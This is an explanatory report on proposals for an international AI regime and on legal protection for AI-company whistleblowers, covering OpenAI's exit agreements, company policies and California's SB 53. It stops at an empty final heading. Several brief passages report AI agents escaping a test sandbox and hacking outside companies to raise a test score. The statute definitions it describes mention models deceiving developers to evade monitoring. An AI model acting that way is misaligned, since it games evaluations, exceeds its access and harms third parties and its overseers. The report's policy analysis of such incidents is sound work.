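# International regulation of AI and legal protection for AI-company whistleblowers: proposals and feasibility

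## Why are an international AI regime and whistleblower protection proposed together?

People who want stronger control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often propose both that governments regulate the most capable systems through common international rules and that the law protect people who report danger or wrongdoing inside the AI companies where they work. The first idea comes from arms control and trade regulation, and the second from employment law. Both respond to the fact that AI companies know far more about their systems than any government does and operate in many countries with different laws.

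Regulators know least about the systems that a company uses only in-house. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a regulator has no independent way to learn which of these systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. The paper adds that a rule may apply only to models above some level of capability or training computation, yet the regulator cannot demand those figures until it has shown that the rule applies. New York State avoids this circularity by requiring large developers to file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years. California's law has no such requirement.

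In 2026, for example, models made by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, broke into the systems of three real organisations during security tests that were accidentally connected to the open internet. The company disclosed this in the summer. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that in August the company's staff found another case, from January, while assembling transcripts for an outside evaluator. They then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for more. No government agency could have run that search, because only the company had the records.

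Oversight is harder across borders because governments have unequal access to AI models and unequal power over them. City AM reported in *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* that Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests models, got no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, while a few vetted American organisations received a version with fewer safeguards. Three months earlier, the White House had used national security powers to force two Anthropic models offline worldwide, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

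### Terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are the usual examples. An international regime is the set of rules, institutions and enforcement arrangements that several states accept for one subject. Civil aviation has one, so an airliner with a valid certificate from its home country can land abroad without being certified again.

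A hospital example illustrates the employment terms. If a nurse discovers that the hospital reuses syringes meant for a single patient and tells the health inspectorate, the nurse is a whistleblower, meaning a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger at an employer. The report is probably a protected disclosure, meaning one that the law shields because of what it contains, who receives it and what the reporter believes. A social media post about the same syringes might not qualify. If the hospital puts the nurse on permanent night shifts because of the report, that is retaliation. Retaliation also includes dismissal, demotion, lawsuits and loss of pay.

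### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment. The agents had hacked at least two outside companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier".

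The open letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and the programmer Simon Willison later put the number at 1,324. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The signatories were still a small minority of staff. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), reproduces an early tally, which uses staff totals from LinkedIn and puts them at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. He also notes the absence of Elon Musk's xAI.

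The signatories wrote that companies may be close to automating AI research itself, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, if that becomes necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down or pause now. They proposed no treaty, agency or limit, and made no request about whistleblowers.

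Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted by Mowshowitz, was more critical. He argued that the phrase "emerging risks" lets the public think of recent security incidents while many signatories have the end of civilisation in mind. Mowshowitz agrees that the ambiguity is deliberate but defends it because it let people who disagree about the danger sign the same statement. That seems right as a tactic. Although the signatures are good evidence that many insiders want the option of a slowdown, the ambiguity makes them poor evidence of how likely those insiders think catastrophe is.

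### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, six weeks after the letter, 27-year-old researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in a thread on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the initial and largest stage of building a model. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reprints the thread. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said that executives voiced this fear more openly in private than to the press, and that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but raced anyway because they thought nobody else would behave responsibly.

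Coxon narrowed the charge in interviews. He said for Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". Gonzales reports that he told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI. This is hard to reconcile with the flat statement that neither company acts responsibly, unless he objects to the race rather than to conduct inside the firm. The Next Web interpreted him that way, as saying that the safety work is real but inadequate to the pressure around it, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

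Coxon left Anthropic after four months with no shares in the company, because shares there vest, or become the employee's own, after six. He kept his equity in OpenAI. Axios reports in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that critics accuse the AI companies of talking up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that suits incumbents. Coxon's lost shares make that explanation less likely in his own case, but they have no bearing on whether his forecast is correct.

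Several colleagues backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making models reliably act as their developers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but that he considered the risk from present models low. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in a personal capacity that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down", and that this was the purpose of the July letter. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and The Next Web notes that many serious researchers give a far lower one, some effectively zero.

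Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, since the American public had turned against data centres in between, and warns that repetition alone can make a claim seem more plausible. Forlini (2026), in the same magazine, objected that Coxon had not said what anyone should do. This is only partly fair, because Coxon's thread raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving model capabilities. He also suggested to WIRED that Anthropic and OpenAI start by agreeing limits on self-improving AI, with international agreements to follow.

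Politicians took up the international part of the proposal. Darren Jones, a former British minister, called for a "new multinational treaty" on superintelligence and wrote to the prime minister, the UN secretary-general and the head of the OECD, according to City AM. He wanted the matter raised at the coming G7 and G20 meetings. On 3 September, five days before the resignation, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence (Hajdari, 2026, *'A gamble with our lives'*).

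### A public warning and a report of misconduct

The Axios headline called Coxon a whistleblower, which fits the ordinary meaning of the word, but it is much less clear whether whistleblower law would protect his thread. Gizmodo noted that Coxon acknowledged he was revealing no secrets. He did not describe a concealed test result or accuse anyone of breaking a particular rule. He also posted his statement publicly, while the law is often written for reports to an agency, a legislator or a superior.

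The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in the US Senate, would protect workers who disclose a violation of law or a failure to respond to a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025). For example, an engineer might tell a federal agency that managers watched a model give usable help with a biological weapon in testing and released it unchanged. That report would concern one decision at one company, and an investigator could ask for the test logs.

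Coxon's warning is about where an industry is heading. Even the Axios journalists who thought it reckless to ignore such warnings conceded that the warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise". A legislature could protect such forecasts too, but a court could test little about them besides the speaker's sincerity.

The July letter is even less like a whistleblower's report. Two of the main employers endorsed it, so their staff had little reason to fear retaliation for signing. But in 2024, soon after a dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, current and former employees wrote a letter about criticism that an employer does not want to hear, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert study, cites that letter in its discussion of whistleblowers.

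### The argument for joining the proposals

The link between the two proposals comes from an argument by AI governance researchers, not from either event of 2026 alone. The argument starts from the problem of detection. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), data centres and chips are the only ingredients of AI work with much of a physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but not a small team trying out a new training method on rented machines. The team's members know what they are doing, though, and any of them might report it.

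*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that whistleblowing has worked particularly well where one side holds the information, with corporate wrongdoing as the standard example. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence among the ways to check compliance with a treaty. Inspectors would meet employees regularly and in person, which would make it harder for an employer to silence its staff.

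*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year, with asylum as one possible protection for those who report. That rating seems reasonable for setting up a reporting channel, but it does not cover how many people in a closely watched laboratory would dare to use it. The nuclear precedent is also weaker than it first appears. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites, has often learned of violations through tips rather than its own work, but those tips came from national government agencies, not directly from engineers.

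Whistleblowers also depend on regulation, because a report achieves little unless somebody can act on it. Ordinary whistleblower law covers reports of illegal activity, and *Certified Safe* (2024) points out that this would help AI workers once regulation specifies which actions are illegal. Without such rules, an engineer whose employer skips a safety test may have no offence to report. If the company does its testing in another country, the engineer's own regulator may also have no power to demand the records. An international body with that power could act on the report.

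Companies also have an interest in safe reporting. The California study argues that a clear process for it can support accountability while limiting the disclosure of trade secrets and the misuse of sensitive information. An insider who finds no competent authority can only go to the press or the public. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) outlines a central office that could help by receiving and investigating tips and offering payment or protection in return. American financial regulators already run such programmes, and the paper suggests that one could be useful under domestic AI rules or an international agreement.

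### The argument for treating them separately

The two proposals do not have to advance together, because a single legislature can protect whistleblowers without any foreign government's agreement. Coons, a Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, a Republican, both sponsor the whistleblower bill, and 22 groups wrote to the responsible Senate committee in support of it, according to Grassley's office.

An international AI regime needs at least two governments. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Starting with only these two would not make agreement easier, because they are the main rivals and each has reason to fear slowing down while the other does not. A law against punishing engineers who report danger creates no comparable fear, because it does not by itself slow anyone's research.

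The two proposals also face different objections. Mowshowitz describes opponents who see any groundwork for a deal as "international tyranny", and one OpenAI signatory, Geoff Penington, expected a coordinated slowdown to raise antitrust problems. Neither objection applies to employment protection for whistleblowers, where the harder questions concern trade secrets and security.

Whistleblower protection also does not have to wait until AI regulation exists. The Senate bill's provision on substantial dangers would cover some conduct that no statute forbids, which weakens the link *Certified Safe* describes between protection and regulation. Jason Wolfe, another OpenAI signatory, suggested a similar order for the larger problem, with stronger domestic transparency first and then the capacity for verifiable international agreements. If a legislature waited for a treaty before protecting whistleblowers,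 its own engineers would remain exposed throughout the negotiations. But one country's statute may do little for an engineer who works in another.

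## What stops people at AI companies from speaking out?

People at AI companies who consider reporting a danger may be bound by contracts that restrict what they can say, and they often have a large holding of company shares to lose. The risk is greater because some depend on their employer for a visa, the job market is small, and it is hard to prove why an employer dismissed someone.

### Contracts and company shares

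Almost every technology company uses confidentiality agreements, which forbid workers from revealing certain information, such as how the company trained a model. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even if it reveals no secrets. For example, Jacob Coxon's resignation thread revealed no secrets, but a non-disparagement agreement could have forbidden most of it.

These terms get much of their force from the way AI companies pay researchers, which is partly in equity. The equity vests in stages, and a person who leaves early loses the unvested part, as Coxon did at Anthropic. This is normal in the technology industry, but it gives someone with a concern a reason to stay quiet until the next vesting date. A clause that lets the company cancel vested equity is much harsher, because the employee has already earned that pay. Employees may also be unable to sell their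 shares freely until the company lists them on an exchange, so their savings can stay tied to a former employer for years.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that OpenAI had departing staff sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign it or later broke it could "lose all vested equity", in Piper's words as quoted by Willison. She estimated that the equity was likely worth millions of dollars.

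Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reprints his statement, in which he conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision on cancelling equity, said he had not known about it and apologised. Vox then obtained a separation letter, signed by a senior executive, that gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested units. It also obtained company documents Altman had signed, which make his account harder to accept, though he may not have read the clause.

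One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign. This put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the press coverage, OpenAI promised former staff in a memo that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. CNBC saw the memo, and *OpenAI Fallout* quotes it. A spokesperson said the company would remove those terms from its standard departure papers.

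A clause like this can keep people quiet without ever being used, because a former employee with $2 million in equity at stake cannot be sure that the company won't take it. That is so even if OpenAI never took anyone's equity, and it may well be right that it didn't. The ban on mentioning the agreement also made it hard for former employees to share their experiences or seek support.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, used non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements. It publicly gave them up in July 2024, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

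### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of the 13 signed anonymously. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower law was little help because many of the risks they feared broke no law. Members of the group also told the New York Times that OpenAI had used hardball tactics to keep workers quiet, in a passage reprinted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

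The letter made four requests of AI companies:

- Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or withhold vested pay from people who voice it.
- Staff should have a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
- Companies should support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
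- Companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

These were requests for voluntary commitments. Cortese, Hong and Lin (2025) object in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* that nobody could enforce such promises without a law behind them. OpenAI backed down on equity because of embarrassment alone, which partly answers their objection. But embarrassment only works when the public knows the terms, and OpenAI's were secret until somebody leaked them.

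### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

A month after the letter, news broke that OpenAI whistleblowers had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, to investigate the company's agreements. They alleged that the agreements made staff give up their right to payments for tips. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that the agreements also appeared to require staff to get permission before taking concerns to regulators. An SEC rule forbids companies from impeding reports to the agency. OpenAI denied ever trying to bar disclosures to regulators.

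Both sides could be describing the same text. If a contract forbids disclosure to any third party and does not mention regulators, an employee without a lawyer will probably think it bans reports to the SEC, even if its drafters never meant it to. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy a few months later, in October 2024.

### Compulsory arbitration

An arbitration clause sends a dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The hearings are usually closed, so colleagues with a similar complaint may never learn of the case.

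Meta used a non-disparagement clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook who wrote a critical memoir, *Careless People*. An emergency arbitration ruling forbids her to promote the book or disparage the company, with a $50,000 fine for each breach. Meta says she signed the agreement voluntarily and must honor it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025). Transformer reports that at a public event in London she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation came close to Facebook. By 2026 her lawyer was saying that he could not promote the book either.

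Meta's argument is fair when a company pays something new for an employee's signature. It would not have helped OpenAI, which offered departing employees only equity they had already earned. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a Senate bill, would stop employers from requiring employees to agree to arbitration before a dispute arises.

### Visas and the small job market

A foreign researcher's right to stay in the country may depend on keeping their job. Under the H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, someone who loses their job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, switch to a different status or leave. That is very little time to look for work and contest a dismissal. It is hard to say how often this keeps people at AI companies quiet, because the best-documented cases are about money and contracts.

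Few companies train the most capable models, so a specialist who falls out with one has only a handful of others to apply to, and their managers often know each other. A rejected applicant rarely learns whether a report they made at an earlier job affected the decision.

The same scarcity protects the most sought-after researchers. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) describes pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars, favourable vesting terms and considerable freedom to discuss their work and the AI race in public. Some have openly criticised their employers' decisions. Their wealth and their employers' reluctance to lose them make speaking out safer. Their openness doesn't show that a contractor who tests models, or a junior engineer on a visa, could do the same.

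### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in January 2026. She had opposed the "adult mode" for ChatGPT that Altman announced the previous October, and Sayidali and colleagues write that she had also raised concerns about child safety. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT adult mode fired*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination. OpenAI gave that as the reason and said the dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that Beiermeister denies discriminating against anyone.

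The public facts fit either account. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, stress that the dismissal came within weeks of her objections. That timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because an executive in charge of product policy objects to products as part of the job, so almost any dismissal would come soon after an objection. More useful evidence is in OpenAI's files: the date of the colleague's complaint, who decided to dismiss her, and how the company had treated others accused of the same thing.

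Most American employees work "at will", meaning that their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. Someone who suspects retaliation therefore has to prove a motive that the employer never needed to write down. Some retaliation claims are wrong, or at least fail when a judge hears the evidence. Victoria Woodall, a senior sales employee at Google in Britain, told a London tribunal that the company had made her redundant for reporting a manager's sexual misconduct. The judge dismissed all three of her claims.

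### What the companies' policies now provide

Only two of the five large American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have published a dedicated whistleblowing policy, and Anthropic has published only part of its policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded in Berlin, has campaigned since July 2025 for all five to publish one. One company, which AIWI has not named, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

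The table shows the position in mid-2026. The entries for xAI and Google DeepMind come mainly from answers they gave in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Google DeepMind reported no changes in 2026, and xAI did not reply to that year's survey.

| Company | Public? | Whom it covers | Where reports go | Outside reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Current staff, interns and contractors; former staff only where EU law requires it | Managers, HR, Legal, Compliance or an anonymous line | Any government authority, without telling the company first; media leaks count as misconduct |
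| Anthropic | Only the policy on breaches of its safety framework | Current and former staff, contractors and research partners, by its own account | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer; an anonymous line | Regulators; no explicit protection for going to the media |
| Google DeepMind | Only Google's general code of conduct | Current and former staff, contractors, partners and suppliers | Board, ethics officer, Compliance, Legal, HR or an outside body | Regulators, and the media in some circumstances, by its own account |
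| Meta | Only a summary in its code of conduct | Current and former staff, contractors and suppliers | Internal channels; a planned AI procedure would add the Chief AI Officer | Regulators; no explicit protection for going to the media |
| xAI | No | xAI employees | Managers, HR or Legal | A competent regulator only |

In its current policy, OpenAI (2026) promises to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and to give an update within 30 days. OpenAI handles concerns about AI safety separately. The Compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and may then pass the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation. An engineer who believes that managers knowingly accepted a serious danger might therefore learn only that the managers had considered it.

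The main text also leaves out former employees, whom the 2024 exit agreements bound. They appear only in an appendix for the European Union.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) nevertheless calls this the most comprehensive policy at any frontier developer, and finds that OpenAI had wholly or partly met eight of its 13 recommendations. Its main reservation, which applies to every company, is that an internal promise not to retaliate usually creates no right that an employee can enforce in court, and standard at-will contracts leave the final decision to management. AIWI also found no way to appeal the outcome of a report.

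Anthropic's public policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) points out that other misconduct falls under internal policies that outsiders cannot read. Jared Kaplan, the officer who received the reports at that time, would understand a technical complaint better than most lawyers, but as a senior executive he is hardly independent of the company's leadership.

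Meta was still writing its procedure for reporting AI dangers when it answered the 2026 survey. xAI's policy explicitly covers only violations of law and lists no specific forms of prohibited retaliation. xAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025) that it keeps the policy private because it applies only to xAI employees. That is a weak reason, since OpenAI's policy is also written for its own workforce, and publishing it has done the company no obvious harm.

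The Future of Life Institute scored the companies' whistleblowing policies out of ten and gave Anthropic 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The gaps between the top three mean little. Google's score depends heavily on its own description of documents that outsiders can't check, and OpenAI got zero for two-way anonymous communication even though its policy describes a line that lets investigators reply to anonymous reporters.

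The companies' survey answers also may not fully match their policies. OpenAI told the institute in both years that it fully protects disclosure to outside parties, and the question gave journalists as an example. But OpenAI added a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies, and the policy itself lists media leaks as misconduct.

### What employees know and trust

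There is little good evidence on whether staff know about their employers' whistleblowing channels or would use them. *Call on AI Companies Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies* reports on interviews that the AIWI campaign's organisers held with current and former insiders, many of whom did not know, understand or trust their employer's system. One was uncomfortable even asking about the procedure, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. The paper gives no sample size, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity may be more worried than most staff.

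A larger survey is under way. AIWI designed it with Coventry University for employees of Microsoft and the five companies in the table. It covers awareness, barriers and channels.

Every question in AIWI's survey is optional and respondents need not name their employer, which should encourage candour. To check that respondents work at these companies, AIWI relies on how it recruits them, how they move through the survey, and questions that outsiders would struggle to answer. AIWI will not be able to tell from these checks how typical the respondents are of their colleagues. It has promised a report.

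The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* looks at workplace culture and concludes that engineers often recognise risks but that conditions at work stop them from acting. The researchers still plan to test this on a larger and broader group.

Distrust of internal channels has some basis. According to SEC figures cited by AIWI, 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported inside the company, while 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so. The second figure is partly to be expected, because an employer can only retaliate over a report it knows about. Even so, it is a reason to see a lawyer before using an internal channel, as AIWI advises.

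### Which restrictions do the reasons for secrecy justify?

Companies have real reasons to keep secrets. A criminal or rival state could use a stolen model without safeguards, and a leaked training method could save a competitor years of work. OpenAI (2026) cites national security when it forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, but it accepts their right to make legally protected disclosures. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets, although Anthropic later endorsed California's.

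These reasons justify a ban on publishing model files, security weaknesses or the details of a dangerous biology test, but not a ban on showing the same test to a government agency that is authorised to receive it and can keep it confidential. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) points out that California already forbids employers from adopting policies that prevent whistleblowing.

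Confidentiality also protects candid debate. Researchers who expect their messages to appear in a newspaper will write fewer of them, including fewer warnings. A company can reasonably ask staff not to publish what colleagues said in a meeting, but that rule can also withhold information the public has a strong interest in hearing, such as Coxon's account of what executives said in private. Fear of dismissal discourages frank discussion too, so the need for candor is also a reason to protect people who raise concerns internally.

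None of these reasons justifies OpenAI's old exit terms. The lifelong ban on criticism protected the company's reputation, and confidentiality agreements already covered its secrets. Keeping the agreement itself secret did not protect any models or research.

The letter's fourth request is the hard case. It concerns a person who has confidential evidence of a serious danger and has already told the company and a regulator without result. A right to publish could expose material that helps an attacker, and the person may have misjudged the danger. But without that right, the person has no further recourse if the regulator does nothing. EU law takes a middle course. According to OpenAI's European appendix, it may protect public disclosure if the authorities failed to act in time, if the danger is imminent, or if reporting to them would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence. OpenAI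 already operates under that rule in Europe, so it would have difficulty arguing that a similar exception is unworkable elsewhere.

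## How far does American law protect AI whistleblowers?

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report that someone has broken the law. Many of the dangers that worry AI workers are legal, so these laws often don't protect workers who report them. New York protects some warnings about such dangers, and California protects a narrower set. A federal bill written for AI workers would offer broader protection, but Congress has not passed it.

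### The gap in existing law

No single federal statute protects whistleblowers in private companies. Congress has legislated one industry at a time and has passed no equivalent law for AI workers. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists nuclear energy in 1978, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010 among the industries covered. San Francisco Public Press found that the laws for aviation, rail and the car industry protect employees and contractors who report any safety hazard, whether or not it breaks a rule.

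AI whistleblowers can sometimes use a law written for another purpose. If a company misleads investors about its technology, an employee who reports it may have a claim under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform. Another federal statute protects employees of defence contractors who disclose certain kinds of information, which could cover staff at AI companies that work for the Pentagon. According to the Senate proceedings on congress.wiki (2026), the Senate passed a bill in May 2026 that would amend this statute to protect contractors' staff even when a federal employee orders the reprisal. Neither law helps an engineer whose only complaint is that a model is dangerous.

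Some laws protect people who warn of a "substantial and specific danger" even when nobody has broken a law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act uses this standard, but only for government employees. Courts consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required a catastrophe.

The word "specific" still excludes many warnings. An engineer who warns that a model could escape through a known flaw in a test network describes a specific danger, but Jacob Coxon's warning about the whole industry would probably not qualify.

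New York applies the standard to private employers in every industry, and its labour law covers contractors as well as employees. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, notes that significant harm to even one person can meet the standard. New York relied on this existing protection when it adopted its own AI safety law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. However, workers normally have to raise the problem with a supervisor before going to a public authority, with exceptions that include imminent danger. The labour law also does little for the many AI researchers who work in California.

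### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The act mostly requires AI companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Its whistleblower clauses (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) add to the state's general whistleblower law, which covers employees in every industry but only when they report illegal conduct.

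The act applies to any company that has trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Some duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. In late January 2026, LawAI counted two companies publicly known to be above the compute threshold, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI qualified as large. That count may be out of date, but it shows that a compute threshold can miss companies whose models are among the most capable.

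Only a "covered employee" is protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law. The act defines this as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include theft of a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that the model runs on) if it causes injury or damage, loss of control of a model if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

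LawAI argues that this definition could cover much of a company's staff or very little of it. A court might include everyone who works on information security, because they help prevent the theft of model weights, or only the few people who handle catastrophic risks. An engineer outside the safety team therefore can't be sure of protection before making a report. Contractors are not covered, although AI companies often hire them to attack models in safety tests.

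A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety only if it results from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property damage.

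The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The legislature excluded lawful federal government activity and information already available elsewhere. LawAI points to stranger omissions, such as cyberattacks of any size that a person directs a model to carry out, and hundreds of deaths if they occur in separate incidents.

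California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who are not "covered", and SB 53 expanded what they can report under it. A company now breaks California law if it misleads the public about catastrophic risk or fails to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. A large developer also breaks the law if it does not follow its own published safety framework. Any employee can report these violations to a government agency. This may prove the more useful half of SB 53, because it is easier to show that a company skipped a test it had promised than to estimate how many people a model might kill.

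The danger provision protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The act does not define "federal authority", and LawAI doubts that it includes members of Congress. The list does not include journalists or the state's Office of Emergency Services, even though companies send their own incident reports to that office.

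Existing law already requires officials to keep the identity of a caller to the attorney general's hotline confidential during their initial review, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). LawAI's further complaint, that the official channels guarantee neither anonymity nor confidentiality, is therefore too harsh on the hotline.

A large developer must let covered employees report dangers and violations anonymously inside the company. It must update the reporter every month and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the report accuses. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs "reasonable cause to believe" the report to win a retaliation case. The act does not forbid the company from trying to identify the reporter, so an honest employee with weak grounds could use the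 channel properly, be identified and punished, and have no claim.

An employee has to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal or other punishment, which is the ordinary civil standard. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same thing without the report. This helps at-will employees because the company has to document its reasons.

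A court can also issue a temporary order, for example to stop a dismissal, and must consider whether the employer's conduct would frighten colleagues into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. Employees who win can recover their legal fees. LawAI puts the state's own penalty at no more than $10,000 per violation, while a company that breaks the act's transparency rules can pay up to $1 million.

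### What the late amendments removed

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to San Francisco Public Press. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the final votes, legislators restricted the danger provision to employees with safety responsibilities. The Assembly committee listed the removal of contractors among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, and narrowed the definition of some critical safety incidents to cases that cause actual harm.

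Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said he could not recall the details of the late changes. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, said that companies had worried about trade secrets and bad publicity, and that too broad a law would let more people use it unfairly. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, had backed an early draft and called the narrowing "concerning".

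The final law protects a covered employee who reasonably believes that the company's activities pose a danger, so it covers warnings before harm occurs, although San Francisco Public Press also reported that it does not. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy made a stronger criticism, that an employee would need a "crystal ball" to know whether a risk was large enough. The reasonable-belief standard partly answers this, since the employee doesn't have to prove that 51 people would have been hurt. But an engineer deciding whether to risk a job will still want to know whether the danger is large enough to qualify.

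### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

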